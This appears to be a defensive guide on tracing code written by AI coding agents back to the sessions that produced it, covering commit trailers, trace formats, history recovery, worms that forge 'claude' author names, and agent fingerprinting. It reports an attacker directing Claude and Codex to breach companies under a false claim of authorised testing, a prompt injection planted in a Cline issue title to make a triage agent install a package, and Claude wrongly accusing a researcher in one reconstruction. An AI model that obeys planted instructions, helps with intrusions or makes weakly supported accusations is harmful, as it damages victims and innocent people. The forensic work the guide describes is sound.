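In June 2026 the research group OALABS analysed a much larger collection of agent logs. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was running Claude Code and Codex there. Before cleaning the machine, the owner downloaded the attacker's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 sessions with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. OALABS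 had Claude write ASF Triage, a program to sort the sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked several of OALABS's requests during this work.

The logs and other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies and showed how little the attacker had contributed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the exploits. He usually described the work as an authorised security exercise. Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. He once asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name and education, and he later confirmed his home IP address to the agent. The researchers used these details and other evidence to assess who he was.

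Anyone who attributed every session in the same logs to the Claude installation's original owner would have blamed a software developer for the attacker's work. File timestamps showed that the installation was months older than the break-in, and when OALABS put the sessions in order, the early ones were the developer's ordinary web projects. The developer's server was compromised on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February someone copied the whole installation to a server that the attacker controlled. Some of the developer's sessions were several months old, so old transcripts are worth looking for even when the default 30 days have long passed.

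OALABS could not confirm from the logs whether the attacker made any money. Claude had written reports that put dollar values on the stolen data, and the attacker had obtained suggestions for extortion and for selling access, but the sessions showed no completed sale or theft of funds. He could have done either without using an agent, in which case the session logs would not record it.

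## How is a commit or pull request linked to the session that made it?

Once responders have collected the session logs, they need to find the session that produced the suspect commit. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent puts a link to the session log in every commit message, but most agents that run on a developer's own machine leave only a product name, or nothing. Without a link, responders have to compare the edits in the logs with the changed lines in the commit.

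### Direct links from the Copilot cloud agent

A commit from the Copilot cloud agent looks roughly like this invented one:

```
author     Copilot

Fix rounding in invoice totals

Co-authored-by: Dana Reyes
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
```

GitHub added the last line in March 2026. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link from the commit to the full session log. The agent is the commit's author, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author.

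Without a signature, all of this is free text that anyone could copy into a forged commit. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has signed every commit since 3 April 2026, and GitHub displays these commits as "Verified". Before then, the agent couldn't work in repositories that required signed commits. A missing badge on a "Copilot" commit is therefore suspicious only if the commit dates from after the change.

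Git's signature covers the whole commit, including the author line and the message, so nobody can change the co-author or the log link afterwards without invalidating the signature. The Copilot agent runs on GitHub's machines, so an attacker who takes over a developer's laptop shouldn't obtain the agent's signing key. The attacker could still use the developer's account to give Copilot a harmful task, which would produce a genuine, verified Copilot commit.

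The co-author line is weaker evidence of who asked for a particular change. It names the account that started the task, but GitHub also lets a user prompt Copilot in a session that someone else started. The harmful request may therefore have come from someone the commit doesn't name, and who made it would be recorded only in the session log.

Anyone with access to the repository can read these logs by default, so a responder inside the company can usually follow the link, but an outside researcher with a leaked copy of a private project cannot. The responder's own list of sessions on GitHub contains only sessions that the responder started or prompted, so it is a poor place to look. GitHub's command-line program can find the session from a pull request's number. For example, `gh agent-task view --repo example/shop 123 --log` prints the log for pull request 123, although GitHub still labels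 this feature a preview.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write

By default, Claude Code adds a co-author trailer to commits with the name of the model active in the session, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6". If the session runs on the web or through Remote Control, which lets a user direct a session on their own machine from another device, Claude Code also adds a link to the session on claude.ai, both in a `Claude-Session` trailer and in the pull request's description. Claude Code adds no link for an ordinary terminal session, so the responder learns that Claude was involved but not in which session. Users can turn off the co-author trailer and the link separately.

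Codex leaves less of a trace in its commits. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), a personal blog post, states that commits made with Codex looked exactly like human ones until early 2026, when OpenAI added a co-author trailer. OpenAI's own pages leave it unclear when the trailer appears. Its *Configuration Reference* tells users to enter an empty string to disable "automatic attribution", which suggests that attribution is on by default, but its *Sample Configuration* says the setting works only when a separate feature, `codex_git_commit`, is on. In *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported finding no marks on the Codex commits in their dataset.

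Some developers add their own attribution to commits made by an agent. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026) explains how to make Codex commit as "Codex" instead of under the developer's name. This author name helps an investigator, but it reflects one person's configuration, not a standard that OpenAI enforces.

Cursor's marks depend on where the agent ran. According to a reply in the forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, agents in the editor or terminal add a "Made with Cursor" trailer, while cloud agents commit as "Cursor Agent" and name the user as co-author. A reply in another thread, *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, gives "Co-authored-by: Cursor" for cloud agents, so both forms are worth searching for. According to a reply in *Attribution settings not working*, the editor and the terminal program have separate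 settings for turning the trailer off, and the setting had no effect in some other editors because of a bug. Even if Cursor wrote all of a developer's commits, the trailer can therefore appear on only some of them.

Starting an agent from another product can also hide the person who started it. Notion, the workspace software, warns that when someone uses it to start a Cursor agent through a shared service account, the commits and pull requests name that account instead of the person. The responder would need Notion's records to find out who started the agent.

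| Agent | Mark in the commit | Session link in the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot as author, requester as co-author, signature | Yes |
| Claude Code on the web or through Remote Control | Claude as co-author | Yes |
| Claude Code in an ordinary terminal session | Claude as co-author | No |
| Codex in the terminal | Codex as co-author, if the feature is on | No |
| Cursor in the editor or terminal | "Made with Cursor" trailer | No |
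| Cursor cloud agent | Cursor Agent as author, user as co-author | No |

These are the defaults, and users can change many of them.

### Agent Trace

A trailer applies to the whole commit. If an agent wrote 30 lines and a person wrote 10, the trailer doesn't show which are which. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for recording this line by line. Cursor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments, meaning a draft open to changes. For the earlier invented login fix, a record might look like this:

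```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7c1e...",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-03T14:02:05Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "3be91c2..." },
  "files": [{
    "path": "login.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(address of the conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 12, "end_line": 12,
                   "content_hash": "murmur3:5d0c41aa" }]
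    }]
  }]
}
```

The record connects line 12 of `login.py`, as it stood in commit `3be91c2`, to one conversation with one model. The contributor type can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. To look up a suspect line, a responder runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it. The responder then finds the record for that commit and file, and the range that contains the line.

Line numbers shift when someone adds code above them, but the content hash, a short code computed from the text of the range, stays the same when the lines move, even to another file. The example in the specification uses MurmurHash, which isn't designed to resist forgery, so a matching hash doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the record. The format also has no field for a signature.

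A valid record must have a version, an ID, a time and a list of files with line ranges, but it can omit much of what an investigator needs, including the commit, the model and the address of the conversation. The specification's minimal example omits all three. From a record like that, an investigator would learn that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, but not which model or conversation produced them.

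Cursor also leaves several practical questions open:

- **Storage.** The records can be in a local file, a database, Git itself or anywhere else, so the responder has to find out where a given team put them.
- **Rebases and merges.** Both can give the code a new commit ID, and the old record then refers to a commit that is no longer in the branch. Cursor expects different tools to handle this in different ways.
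- **Scripts.** An agent can write a script that writes the code. Cursor wants tools to attribute that code to the agent, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs, but leaves the method to each tool.

*Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026), from the Japanese technology company Classmethod, reports a further problem found in a hands-on test with Claude Code. In Git, an edit belongs to no commit until someone commits it. Cursor's sample software runs before that, when the agent changes a file, so it records the parent of the commit that will contain the edit. In the login example, it would record the parent `41ab` instead of `3be91c2`, and a lookup through `git blame` would miss the record. A responder who finds no record under the suspect commit should therefore check under its parent too.

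The test also showed how approximate the line ranges can be. Claude Code wrote lines 1 to 6 of a file, and a person then added a function at the end. The recorded range stayed correct only because the person added nothing higher up. Cursor's sample software did not write the content hashes that would have corrected for a shift. The tester had typed the model name into the script by hand, because Claude Code does not include the model in the data it passes to such scripts after an edit. The tester also told version control to ignore the file of records, so it would have stayed on one machine.

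Several companies have endorsed the format, but its use is harder to judge. *Agent Trace* (2026), from Devin's developer Cognition, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as supporters. In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found "early signals of adoption", with support from the agents Cline and OpenCode, and advised teams to assess the format. In June, Classmethod found that there was still no standard tool for reading the records and that Git had no built-in support for them. Most responders are therefore unlikely to find these records.

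### Git AI, a tool that keeps the records in Git

Thoughtworks names Git AI as one implementation of Agent Trace. It is an open-source extension for Git whose makers are now part of OpenAI. As Git AI describes the process, it has three steps:

1. After each tool call that could change files, the agent runs a Git AI command that compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks lines that a person edits between those calls as human. These checkpoints stay in a local folder until the next commit.
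2. When someone commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of files, sessions and line ranges. It attaches the list to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores separately, so adding it doesn't change the commit's ID. The note also contains the agent, the model, the person, and a link to the session's messages.
3. If someone later rebases, squashes or amends the commit, Git AI works out which lines survived and writes a new note for the new commit.

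A responder can read the notes with `git log --show-notes=ai`. An invented note for a commit with two sessions might contain:

```
export.py
  session_1 1-34
auth.py
  session_2 51-56
```

An ordinary copy of the repository doesn't include notes, so the responder may first have to download them from `refs/notes/ai`. According to an older Git AI page, GitHub accepts the notes but doesn't show them on its website, so someone who checks only the commit page could think that none exist.

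The note only points to the sessions, which are stored on the developer's machine or on a server run by Git AI or the employer. On Git AI's own platform, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript, according to Git AI's *Changelog*. A responder may identify the session within seconds but then have to ask the developer under investigation to open it.

Git AI relies on agents to report their own edits rather than guessing from the code's style, so an edit that no agent reports goes unrecorded. Git AI lists several failures that it has since fixed. Copilot, Codex and Cursor each renamed or added an editing tool, and Git AI silently stopped tracking the affected edits. Some squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks lost their notes or got the wrong ones. An earlier version also credited people with agent-written lines that fell between two AI edits. A note that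 ties a line to a session is therefore better evidence than a "human" label, which may only mean that no agent reported the edit. The responder should also check which version of Git AI the developer had at the time.

Another open-source tool, agentdiff, stores Agent Trace records in Git and can sign each one with the developer's key, so that later changes to the record can be detected. The signature can't show that the record was true when the tool made it. These descriptions of both tools come from their makers.

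### Matching a commit to a session without a link

In most cases, the commit or pull request will have no session link and no trace record, so the responder has to test each session that could have made the change.

To identify the change, the responder notes the commit's parent, changed lines and dates. If a squash merge produced the commit, the original commits in the pull request are easier to match to a session because each contains work from fewer people and agents.

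**Tracing a commit involves listing every session that had the repository open.** For local sessions, the working directory in each log entry shows which repository was open. The search should include all machines with a copy of the project, separate working copies, subagents' files, cloud agents and automated jobs. It makes sense to start with the name on the commit, but the search shouldn't be limited to that person's sessions, because anyone can type any name.

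A responder can search the session logs for the commit's ID in seconds. The best match is the shortened ID in the output of `git commit`. For a pull request, it is a command such as `gh pr create` followed by the new pull request's address. The responder has to check which command produced the match, since the same ID in the output of `git log` shows only that the agent viewed the commit. A session with no match may still be the source of the change, because the developer may have committed the agent's work by hand or a rebase may have changed the ID.

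Even a genuine match answers only who created the commit, so the responder still has to trace the lines themselves.

**Investigators can rank the sessions by parent commit and time.** The best candidate is a session that was working from the commit's parent shortly before the commit. The log may show the parent in the output of a Git command, and exported telemetry sometimes includes it. The reflog shows when that copy of the project moved to the parent. Ranking the other sessions lower is safer than discarding them, because an agent's edits can sit uncommitted for days while the developer pulls newer commits, so the edits may be older than the parent. The author date may also be misleading, because amending a commit normally leaves that date unchanged.

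To replay each session's edits, the responder checks out the commit the session started from in an isolated copy of the project and applies the logged edits in order. If the text an edit call was supposed to replace isn't in the file, something outside the log changed the file first. If the session later read the same file, the responder can correct the replay using the result, which contains the file's actual contents at that time.

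Changes are harder to trace when the agent made them by running a script in the terminal. Running the script again could repeat the attack, so the responder should rerun it only on a disposable machine without network access. If the script depended on a download that has since changed, the responder may be unable to reproduce its output and would have to mark the affected lines as uncertain.

The replay's result can be compared with the commit line by line. The basic measure is the fraction of the commit's changed lines that the replay reproduces. Removed lines need a separate count, because the sabotage may consist of deleting a check. Distinctive lines should count more than closing brackets and common imports, which could match almost any session.

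The comparison should use only text that the agent wrote during the session. A plain search of the log also finds lines that the agent only read, so an agent that reviewed the malicious code would look like its author. An agent may also have copied a function from elsewhere in the project. In that case, the match shows which session added the function to this file, but someone else may have written it originally.

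Some tools make this comparison automatically when the developer commits. agentdiff matches recorded edits against the changes about to be committed. According to Classmethod, Cursor uses signatures of individual changed lines to estimate how much of a company's committed code AI wrote. Matching is easier at commit time than weeks later because fewer people and programs have changed the code since the agent wrote it.

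### A worked example

This example is invented. Dana Reyes's project `shop` contains a harmful commit, `c71d0e4`, made on 4 March at 16:20 UTC. Its parent is her login fix, `3be91c2`. The commit adds 40 lines and removes none. Of these, 34 are in `export.py`, which lets users download their orders, and 6 are in `auth.py`. Three of the lines in `auth.py` log in anyone who sends a certain hidden header. The commit message has no trailer.

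Three sessions had used this folder:

- **Session A**, 4 March, 14:30 to 16:21. Dana asked for the export feature.
- **Session B**, 4 March, 15:10 to 15:25. The request was to speed up the login check.
- **Session C**, 3 March, 09:10 to 09:40. Dana asked for a sales report.

Session C ended more than four hours before the parent commit existed, which makes it an unlikely source, but the responder replays it anyway in case its edits were still in the folder the next day. The results are:

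| Comparison | Session A | Session B | Session C | No logged session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 24 lines (60%) | 6 lines (15%) | 4 lines (10%) | 10 lines (25%) |
| After running the formatter | 30 lines (75%) | 6 lines (15%) | 4 lines (10%) | 4 lines (10%) |

The rows add up to more than 100% because session A also wrote all four lines that match session C: `import csv`, `return None` and two closing brackets. The responder can set session C aside.

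Dana's editor runs a formatter, a program that rearranges code into a standard layout, whenever she saves a file. The formatter split two very long lines from session A into six shorter ones, none of which exactly matches the log. When the responder runs the same version of the formatter on the replayed file, all six match, and session A's share rises from 60% to 75%. If the formatter had also rearranged old code elsewhere in the file, the commit would contain many more changed lines that no session had deliberately written. Running the formatter on the parent commit would identify them.

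Four lines in `export.py` that print an error message match no session. Dana remembers adding them by hand. Session A last edited the file at 15:50, and the lines were there when it read the file again at 16:15, so they were added between those times without a logged edit. This fits Dana's account, but it would also fit an agent session whose log is missing.

A small edit by a person can change the score a lot. If Dana had also renamed a variable that appears in 20 of the 24 exact matches, session A's share in the first row would have fallen to 10%, the same as session C's. The responder would then need to mask variable names before comparing the lines, and could describe the matches as session A's code with later changes.

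Commit `c71d0e4` contains changes from two sessions. Session B wrote all six of the commit's lines in `auth.py` in a single edit at 15:18. Those lines were still uncommitted at 16:20, when session A ran `git commit -a`, and the `-a` option added them to its commit. Session A's log contains that command and Git's output with the commit hash, and session A wrote by far the largest share of the commit's lines, but it never edited `auth.py`. A responder who relied only on the hash and the line counts would blame the wrong session. To find out where the harmful instruction came from, the responder has to read session B's log.

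Here the two sessions worked on different files, so the responder could replay them separately. If session B had rewritten some of session A's new code, B's edits would fail on a clean copy of the parent commit, because the text they replace wouldn't exist yet. The responder would have to replay the edits from both logs together in time order and label each line with the last session that wrote it.

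### Stating how certain the match is

Session A wrote 75% of the lines but none of the harmful ones. Its share of the lines is not the probability that it was responsible, so a report should give the totals but base its conclusion on the suspect lines.

It also helps to state separately who wrote the lines, who committed them and who asked for them, because the evidence for each can differ greatly. If an edit call contains distinctive lines word for word and the log also links the session to the commit, "session B wrote these lines" is reasonable wording, provided the log is genuine. If the lines match but nothing connects the session to the commit, "probably wrote" is safer. If only the time and folder match, the session "could have" made the change. Lines without a match are more accurately described as having "no logged origin" than as human-written.

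For the commit in the example, the finding could read:

> Session A created commit `c71d0e4`. Session B wrote the three harmful lines at 15:18, and no other logged session edited the file containing them after the parent commit. Four harmless lines have no logged origin, and Dana Reyes says she wrote them. These conclusions assume that the logs are complete and unaltered. We do not yet know who started session B or what caused it to write the harmful lines.

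## What if that link is missing or forged?

In the invented example, the responder could trace the harmful lines because commit `c71d0e4` was still in the project's history. If Dana had squash-merged it and deleted the branch, session A's log would still contain that ID, but a search of the main branch would not find it. Attackers can also create a false link. In 2026, several worms (self-spreading malicious programs) committed code under the name "claude", which could send a responder looking for a session that never existed.

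### How the link gets lost

Squash merges, rebases, force-pushes and deleted branches can all hide the original commits, which often survive somewhere else for a while:

| Event | What the main branch no longer shows | Where the original may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Squash merge | The separate commits and perhaps their trailers | The pull request on GitHub, the developer's copy |
| Rebase | The original commit IDs and signatures | The reflog of the copy where someone ran the rebase |
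| Force-push | The overwritten commits | The reflog, the pull request's timeline |
| Deleted branch | Any commits that nobody had merged | The pull request, the reflog, forks |

If a developer pastes in an agent's code and commits it by hand, recovering old history won't help, because no commit ever contained a link. The responder then has only the session logs and the line-by-line comparison.

### Recovering the original commits

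The best place to start is a copy of the developer's whole repository folder, because a fresh download from the server contains only the commits that a branch or tag can reach. In the copy, `git reflog` lists where the branches have pointed, and `git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs` lists stored commits that no branch or tag can reach. By default, Git keeps the reflog entries for these unreachable commits for 30 days, and a later clean-up can then delete the commits. Running `git branch rescue <commit-id>` protects a commit from deletion.

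GitHub keeps a reference to each pull request's last commit, even after someone squash-merges the pull request and deletes its branch. The command `git fetch origin pull/123/head` downloads the original commits of pull request 123, including their trailers. If the author force-pushed during the review, this reference leads only to the final version. The pull request's timeline usually gives the earlier commit's ID, which the responder can try to open on GitHub.

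GitHub's records can also show who uploaded a commit. A repository's activity page lists pushes, force-pushes and branch deletions with the account behind each one. On GitHub's enterprise plan, the organisation's audit log also covers pushes and downloads, and can identify the access token used. GitHub has kept these Git events for only seven days, compared with 180 days for other events, so the team should export them at once.

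Public projects also have GH Archive, an independent record of GitHub events such as new issues, new branches and pushes. Anyone can search it by project, account and date. It doesn't cover private repositories, and it stores descriptions of events rather than the code itself.

### The Cline reconstruction

Cline is a coding agent distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated program, on users' machines. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours. An investigator then asked Claude Code who had pushed the malicious commit and what else they had done. The published session, *Claude Code transcript*, shows how much public records can restore and how easily an investigator can misread them.

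The first find was an issue that an account called `glthub-actions` had opened on Cline's GitHub page on 28 January at 03:51 UTC. The account's name imitates GitHub's own `github-actions`. The issue's title was a prompt injection meant to make the Claude-based workflow that sorted Cline's new issues install a "helper" package before continuing. About five minutes later, someone closed the issue and changed the title to "user error", but GH Archive still had the original.

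That title pointed to a commit the attacker had made in a fork ten minutes earlier. GitHub showed the commit under Cline's own address, as with the false Rauch commit, but no branch or pull request contained it. Claude retrieved it from GitHub by its ID and found that it replaced Cline's package settings with a few lines that downloaded and ran a script. Claude also recovered three later commits by the same account, the last dated 30 January, which showed that the attacker had kept changing the script.

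The attacker had stored the script as a gist, a short text on GitHub's sharing service, but the gist no longer existed. Neither GH Archive nor the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had a copy. Claude guessed that the script sent a stolen key to a particular server. That server belonged to Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had discovered the weakness in Cline's workflow, not to the attacker.

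**The first report also accused Khan of publishing the malicious package.** It treated his test account and `glthub-actions` as parts of one operation and described the release as his proof of concept. Claude withdrew the accusation after Khan told the investigators that two test accounts were his but `glthub-actions` was not. His denial is not independent evidence, but the accusation was also weakly supported, since it was based on the accounts' use of similar techniques against the same project. Khan had been testing his prompt injections in a public copy of Cline since 2 January, so anyone could have copied them. The transcript gives copying as the likely explanation for the similarity, but contains no record of the attacker visiting the public copy.

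In its advisory, republished in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline blames "an unauthorized party" with a compromised npm token and doesn't name Khan as the culprit. In a later account, it calls the publisher "a third party" and describes Khan only as the researcher who reported the weakness.

| Finding in the reconstruction | Cline's own account |
|---|---|
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a stolen npm token | Confirmed |
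| Khan published it (later withdrawn) | An unnamed third party did |
| Khan privately reported the weakness on 1 January (marked unverified) | Confirmed, and Cline did not act on it until 9 February |
| The publisher's identity is unknown | Not named |

According to Cline, the token still worked eight days after Khan went public because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token when it tried to replace its credentials. The npm page it used to check showed no active tokens.

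The malicious release may never have been a commit, although the investigator's question assumed it was. According to the fuller copy of the advisory published by Miggo, a security company, only the package's settings file differed from the legitimate version 2.2.3. Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, concluded from npm's metadata that the attacker had probably used a long-lived token to bypass Cline's normal release process. Someone with such a token can edit a package on their own machine and upload it directly. The commits that Claude recovered were part of an earlier attack and contained a different install script.

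The biggest gap concerns the agent that sorted Cline's issues. The recovered title shows what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Without a log of the agent's session, the reconstruction could not show whether the agent obeyed, or whether `glthub-actions` obtained the token that someone used three weeks later.

### Worms that committed as "claude"

The worms of 2026 steal developers' credentials and use them to plant malicious code in every project they can reach. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes how one of them disguised its commits. JFrog, a software security company, found the worm in an npm package in June. Its researchers decrypted text hidden in the program and found the author name "claude", the address `claude@users.noreply.github.com` and the commit message "fix: resolve lint warnings". They searched GitHub for that combination and got 14 results.

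The oldest commit appeared to be about 13 years old, which would date it to long before Claude existed. The worm had copied the date of each project's last genuine commit so that its own change would look just as old. GitHub's activity records showed that all of these commits had arrived within the previous few days from the account of a developer called ocrybit. JFrog counted 57 backdated commits across nine GitHub organisations and concluded that the worm had stolen ocrybit's credentials.

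A responder who looked only at recent author dates would have missed every one of them. The push record gives a more reliable time and identifies the account, but it cannot show whether the account's owner made the push. The count may be low. Someone quietly removed most of the malicious commits soon after JFrog found them, and JFrog could not inspect the about 4,500 contributions that ocrybit's account had made to private projects that month.

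JFrog suggests that the name "claude" made a new install script look like routine work by an AI assistant. The worm also contained code to commit as Dependabot, Renovate or GitHub Actions when it changed a project's automated workflows, though JFrog never saw it do this. In July, a variant appeared in the npm package jscrambler. *IronWorm Returns as jscrambler, Rustier Than Ever* (Satou, 2026) reports that the variant spread by uploading packages directly to the registry, which leaves no commit to trace.

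Hades, another worm from June, used the same disguise. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, examined a commit on one of the accounts it had taken over and gave three reasons to doubt its author line:

- Claude Code normally names Claude only as a co-author, so someone has to change the settings deliberately to make Claude the author.
- The email address was in an old format that GitHub no longer gives to new accounts.
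- The commit had no signature, so nothing tied the name to an account.

These points show that someone set the name on purpose. They don't rule out an agent, because a developer can configure Claude Code to commit as Claude, but they remove the only reason to suspect one. The attacker also changed the disguise to suit the project. In one maintainer's projects, the commits carried the name `github-actions`. In a Microsoft project, the attacker used a real contributor's stolen token and backdated the commit to 2020.

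### The disputed SAP commits

What happened at SAP, the German business software company, is less clear. On 29 April 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud infected four of its npm packages. At 11:23 UTC, a commit with the author address `claude@users.noreply.github.com` changed the release workflow of an SAP project. Two minutes later, an infected package was on npm. At 12:12, a second commit under the same name removed part of the evidence and added files that would run the malware again.

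Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* claims that Claude Code did provide the access. In this account, the malware found a Claude Code integration on a developer's infected machine and used the integration's permissions to commit to SAP's repository, without needing a separate GitHub token. If so, the integration may have left its own records, which would be a priority for responders.

Analyses of related malware suggest a simpler explanation, that the name was hardcoded in the worm. JFrog found "claude" as a hardcoded author name in IronWorm. *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (Aguirre, 2026) reports the same address hardcoded in a worm that spread through the npm package keyv and hundreds of others in August. Other researchers consider that worm a descendant of the Mini Shai-Hulud family. But neither analysis covers the SAP malware itself, and attackers can change their methods between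 versions.

I think the simpler explanation is more likely.

Mend publishes code for several other steps of the attack, but no code that takes control of a Claude integration. It also reports that the commits were unsigned, as they would be if someone had pushed them with ordinary Git under an invented author name. But an agent running Git on a developer's machine can also produce unsigned commits, so the missing signatures aren't decisive.

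Several records could settle the question:

| Evidence | If the attacker used the integration | If the malware supplied the name |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's record of the push | A credential issued to the Claude integration | A stolen developer token or another credential |
| Apps with access to the repository | A Claude app with permission to write | Possibly none |
| Logs on the infected machine | Claude Code creating the commit at 11:23 | Another program calling Git or GitHub |
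| The decrypted SAP malware | Code that operates the integration | The name and address as fixed text |

The push record is the best place to start, but it might not be enough. If the malware used a local copy of Claude Code to make the commit, the push could have used the developer's ordinary credentials, and GitHub would record the same account in both cases. Investigators would then need the machine's session and process logs to tell the two explanations apart. Finding the fixed name in the malware would show that it could forge the author, but not that it did so here.

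### What "Verified" proves when the token is stolen

Mend recommends requiring signed commits for changes to workflow files, which would have blocked both SAP commits. The August worm could get around that defence. Aguirre found that it created commits through GitHub's API instead of uploading them with Git. GitHub signs commits made this way with its own key, so they can carry the green "Verified" badge even when the token was stolen. Aguirre analysed text decoded from the malware but did not trace it as it ran, so responders should still check the author and signature on each commit.

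The attacker in the Cline case got the same benefit without malware. `glthub-actions` created its four malicious commits on GitHub's website, and GitHub signed them all.

In these cases, the badge proves that GitHub created the commit for someone with working credentials and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the account's owner approved the change, or that the agent named in the commit took part. The responder next needs to know which key made the signature. A developer's own key points to a machine or a stolen key file, while GitHub's key points to a login or token, whose use the audit log may record.

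The August worm also put its commits where they would attract the least attention. According to Aguirre, it skipped the branches that Dependabot and Copilot normally use, and used others that people were more likely to merge. A search limited to the usual bot branches would therefore miss these commits.

### How malicious packages got valid build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement of which workflow built a package and from which commit. Many npm packages carry one in the SLSA provenance format. It is meant to expose packages that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password, but two of the 2026 worms bypassed it.

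Hades made its own attestations from inside a victim's build system. Fogel's account and JFrog's description of the same publishing method in IronWorm suggest these steps:

1. The malware runs inside a project's GitHub Actions job, which is allowed to publish the package.
2. It asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived proof that the request comes from that job.
3. It exchanges the token with npm for permission to publish. This system, called trusted publishing, exists so that projects don't have to store long-lived passwords.
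4. It uses the job's identity to get a signing certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service, and signs a statement that the official workflow built the package.
5. It publishes the infected package with that statement attached.

The signature is valid because the malware really was running in the official workflow.

The malicious keyv 6.0.0 got its attestation more directly. Aguirre explains that the attacker had already altered the project's source, and the maintainer's normal release workflow then built the package from that source and accurately recorded its origin. The August worm also contained code for making attestations, but that code wasn't needed for this package.

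A valid attestation can still help an investigation, because it identifies the commit and workflow run that produced the package. The responder can then read the run's log and find out who pushed the commit. A missing attestation can also be useful. Mend considers its absence from the malicious version the clearest sign of the SAP attack, because every earlier version of the package had one.

### Can an agent's habits identify it?

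If the name, trailer and signature are all missing or unreliable, a behavioural fingerprint may still suggest which product made the change. This fingerprint is a set of measurable patterns in commits, pull requests and code.

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) tested the idea on 33,580 pull requests from five agents. He measured 53 features, such as commit message length and the number of files changed, then removed redundant ones, leaving 41. He trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pull request had been used for testing.

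The headline result is an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's "Codex" labels that are right, with recall, the share of real Codex pull requests that it finds. But Codex supplied 65% of the data, so a classifier that labeled every pull request "Codex" would be right 65% of the time. The 97.2% matches the average F1 weighted by each agent's share of the data. Weighting all five agents equally gives about 89%.

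The classifier did worst on Claude Code. When it labeled a pull request as Claude Code's, it was right 82% of the time, but it identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the rest to Devin, another coding agent. All of the data came from these five agents, so the classifier could not label a pull request as the work of a person or some other agent.

A second study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, August 2026), addresses several of these problems. It adds 6,618 pull requests submitted by people and removes trailers, links and product names before measuring anything. Removing them matters because some of Claude Code's apparent habits came only from the trailer that the dataset had used to identify its pull requests.

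| Agent | Share of agent data | F1, first study | F1, AgenTag, text only, labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The two F1 columns use different features, so the gap between them isn't due only to removing labels. AgenTag measured the labels' effect separately and found that restoring them raised Claude Code's score from 0.45 to 0.72 but barely changed Codex's. With all its features, AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.957, or 0.840 with the agents counted equally.

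Removing the labels also showed that checking whether commit messages had several lines helped to identify Codex because its messages were short. The first study had described them as unusually detailed and multi-line. Trailers had made other agents' one-line messages look longer. With trailers, 55% of Copilot's messages had several lines, but only 2% did without them.

AgenTag can also flag a pull request that doesn't resemble the work of any agent it was trained on. To test this, Ghaleb trained it on four agents and tested it on a fifth. Given one pull request from the fifth agent and one from the other four, it would rate the fifth agent's as less familiar about 84% of the time. He considers this good enough to choose pull requests for review, but not to decide who wrote them. The system separated agents' work from people's with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Some of the "human" examples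 were mislabelled, since at least 5% of them openly mentioned AI help.

Most of the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages, with very little from the code. That is a drawback when the evidence is a few suspicious lines, or when a squash merge has replaced the original messages. The agents' habits also change over time. When Ghaleb trained AgenTag on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, its score for Claude Code fell to 0.43. The dataset ended in July 2025.

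**Neither study tested deliberate imitation.** Ghaleb points out that a user could avoid detection by telling an agent to write in a plain, human style, and leaves such tests to future work. Someone could also imitate an agent. In AgenTag's data, 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan", which anyone can type. The worms imitated agents less carefully than that. The typical Claude Code commit in the data had a summary followed by a detailed list, but IronWorm's had only the line "fix: resolve lint warnings". The mismatch is a reason to doubt the author line, though a short message alone doesn't prove a forgery.

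### Why the product's name rarely identifies the session

Suppose a company has 20 developers who each run 10 agent sessions a day, and a harmful commit could have come from any session in the past five working days. That makes 1,000 candidates. If 60% of the sessions used Claude Code, then knowing for certain that Claude Code wrote the commit leaves:

1,000 × 0.60 = 600 sessions

The chance of picking the right one at random rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. Other evidence narrows the search much faster:

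| Evidence | Sessions left |
|---|---|
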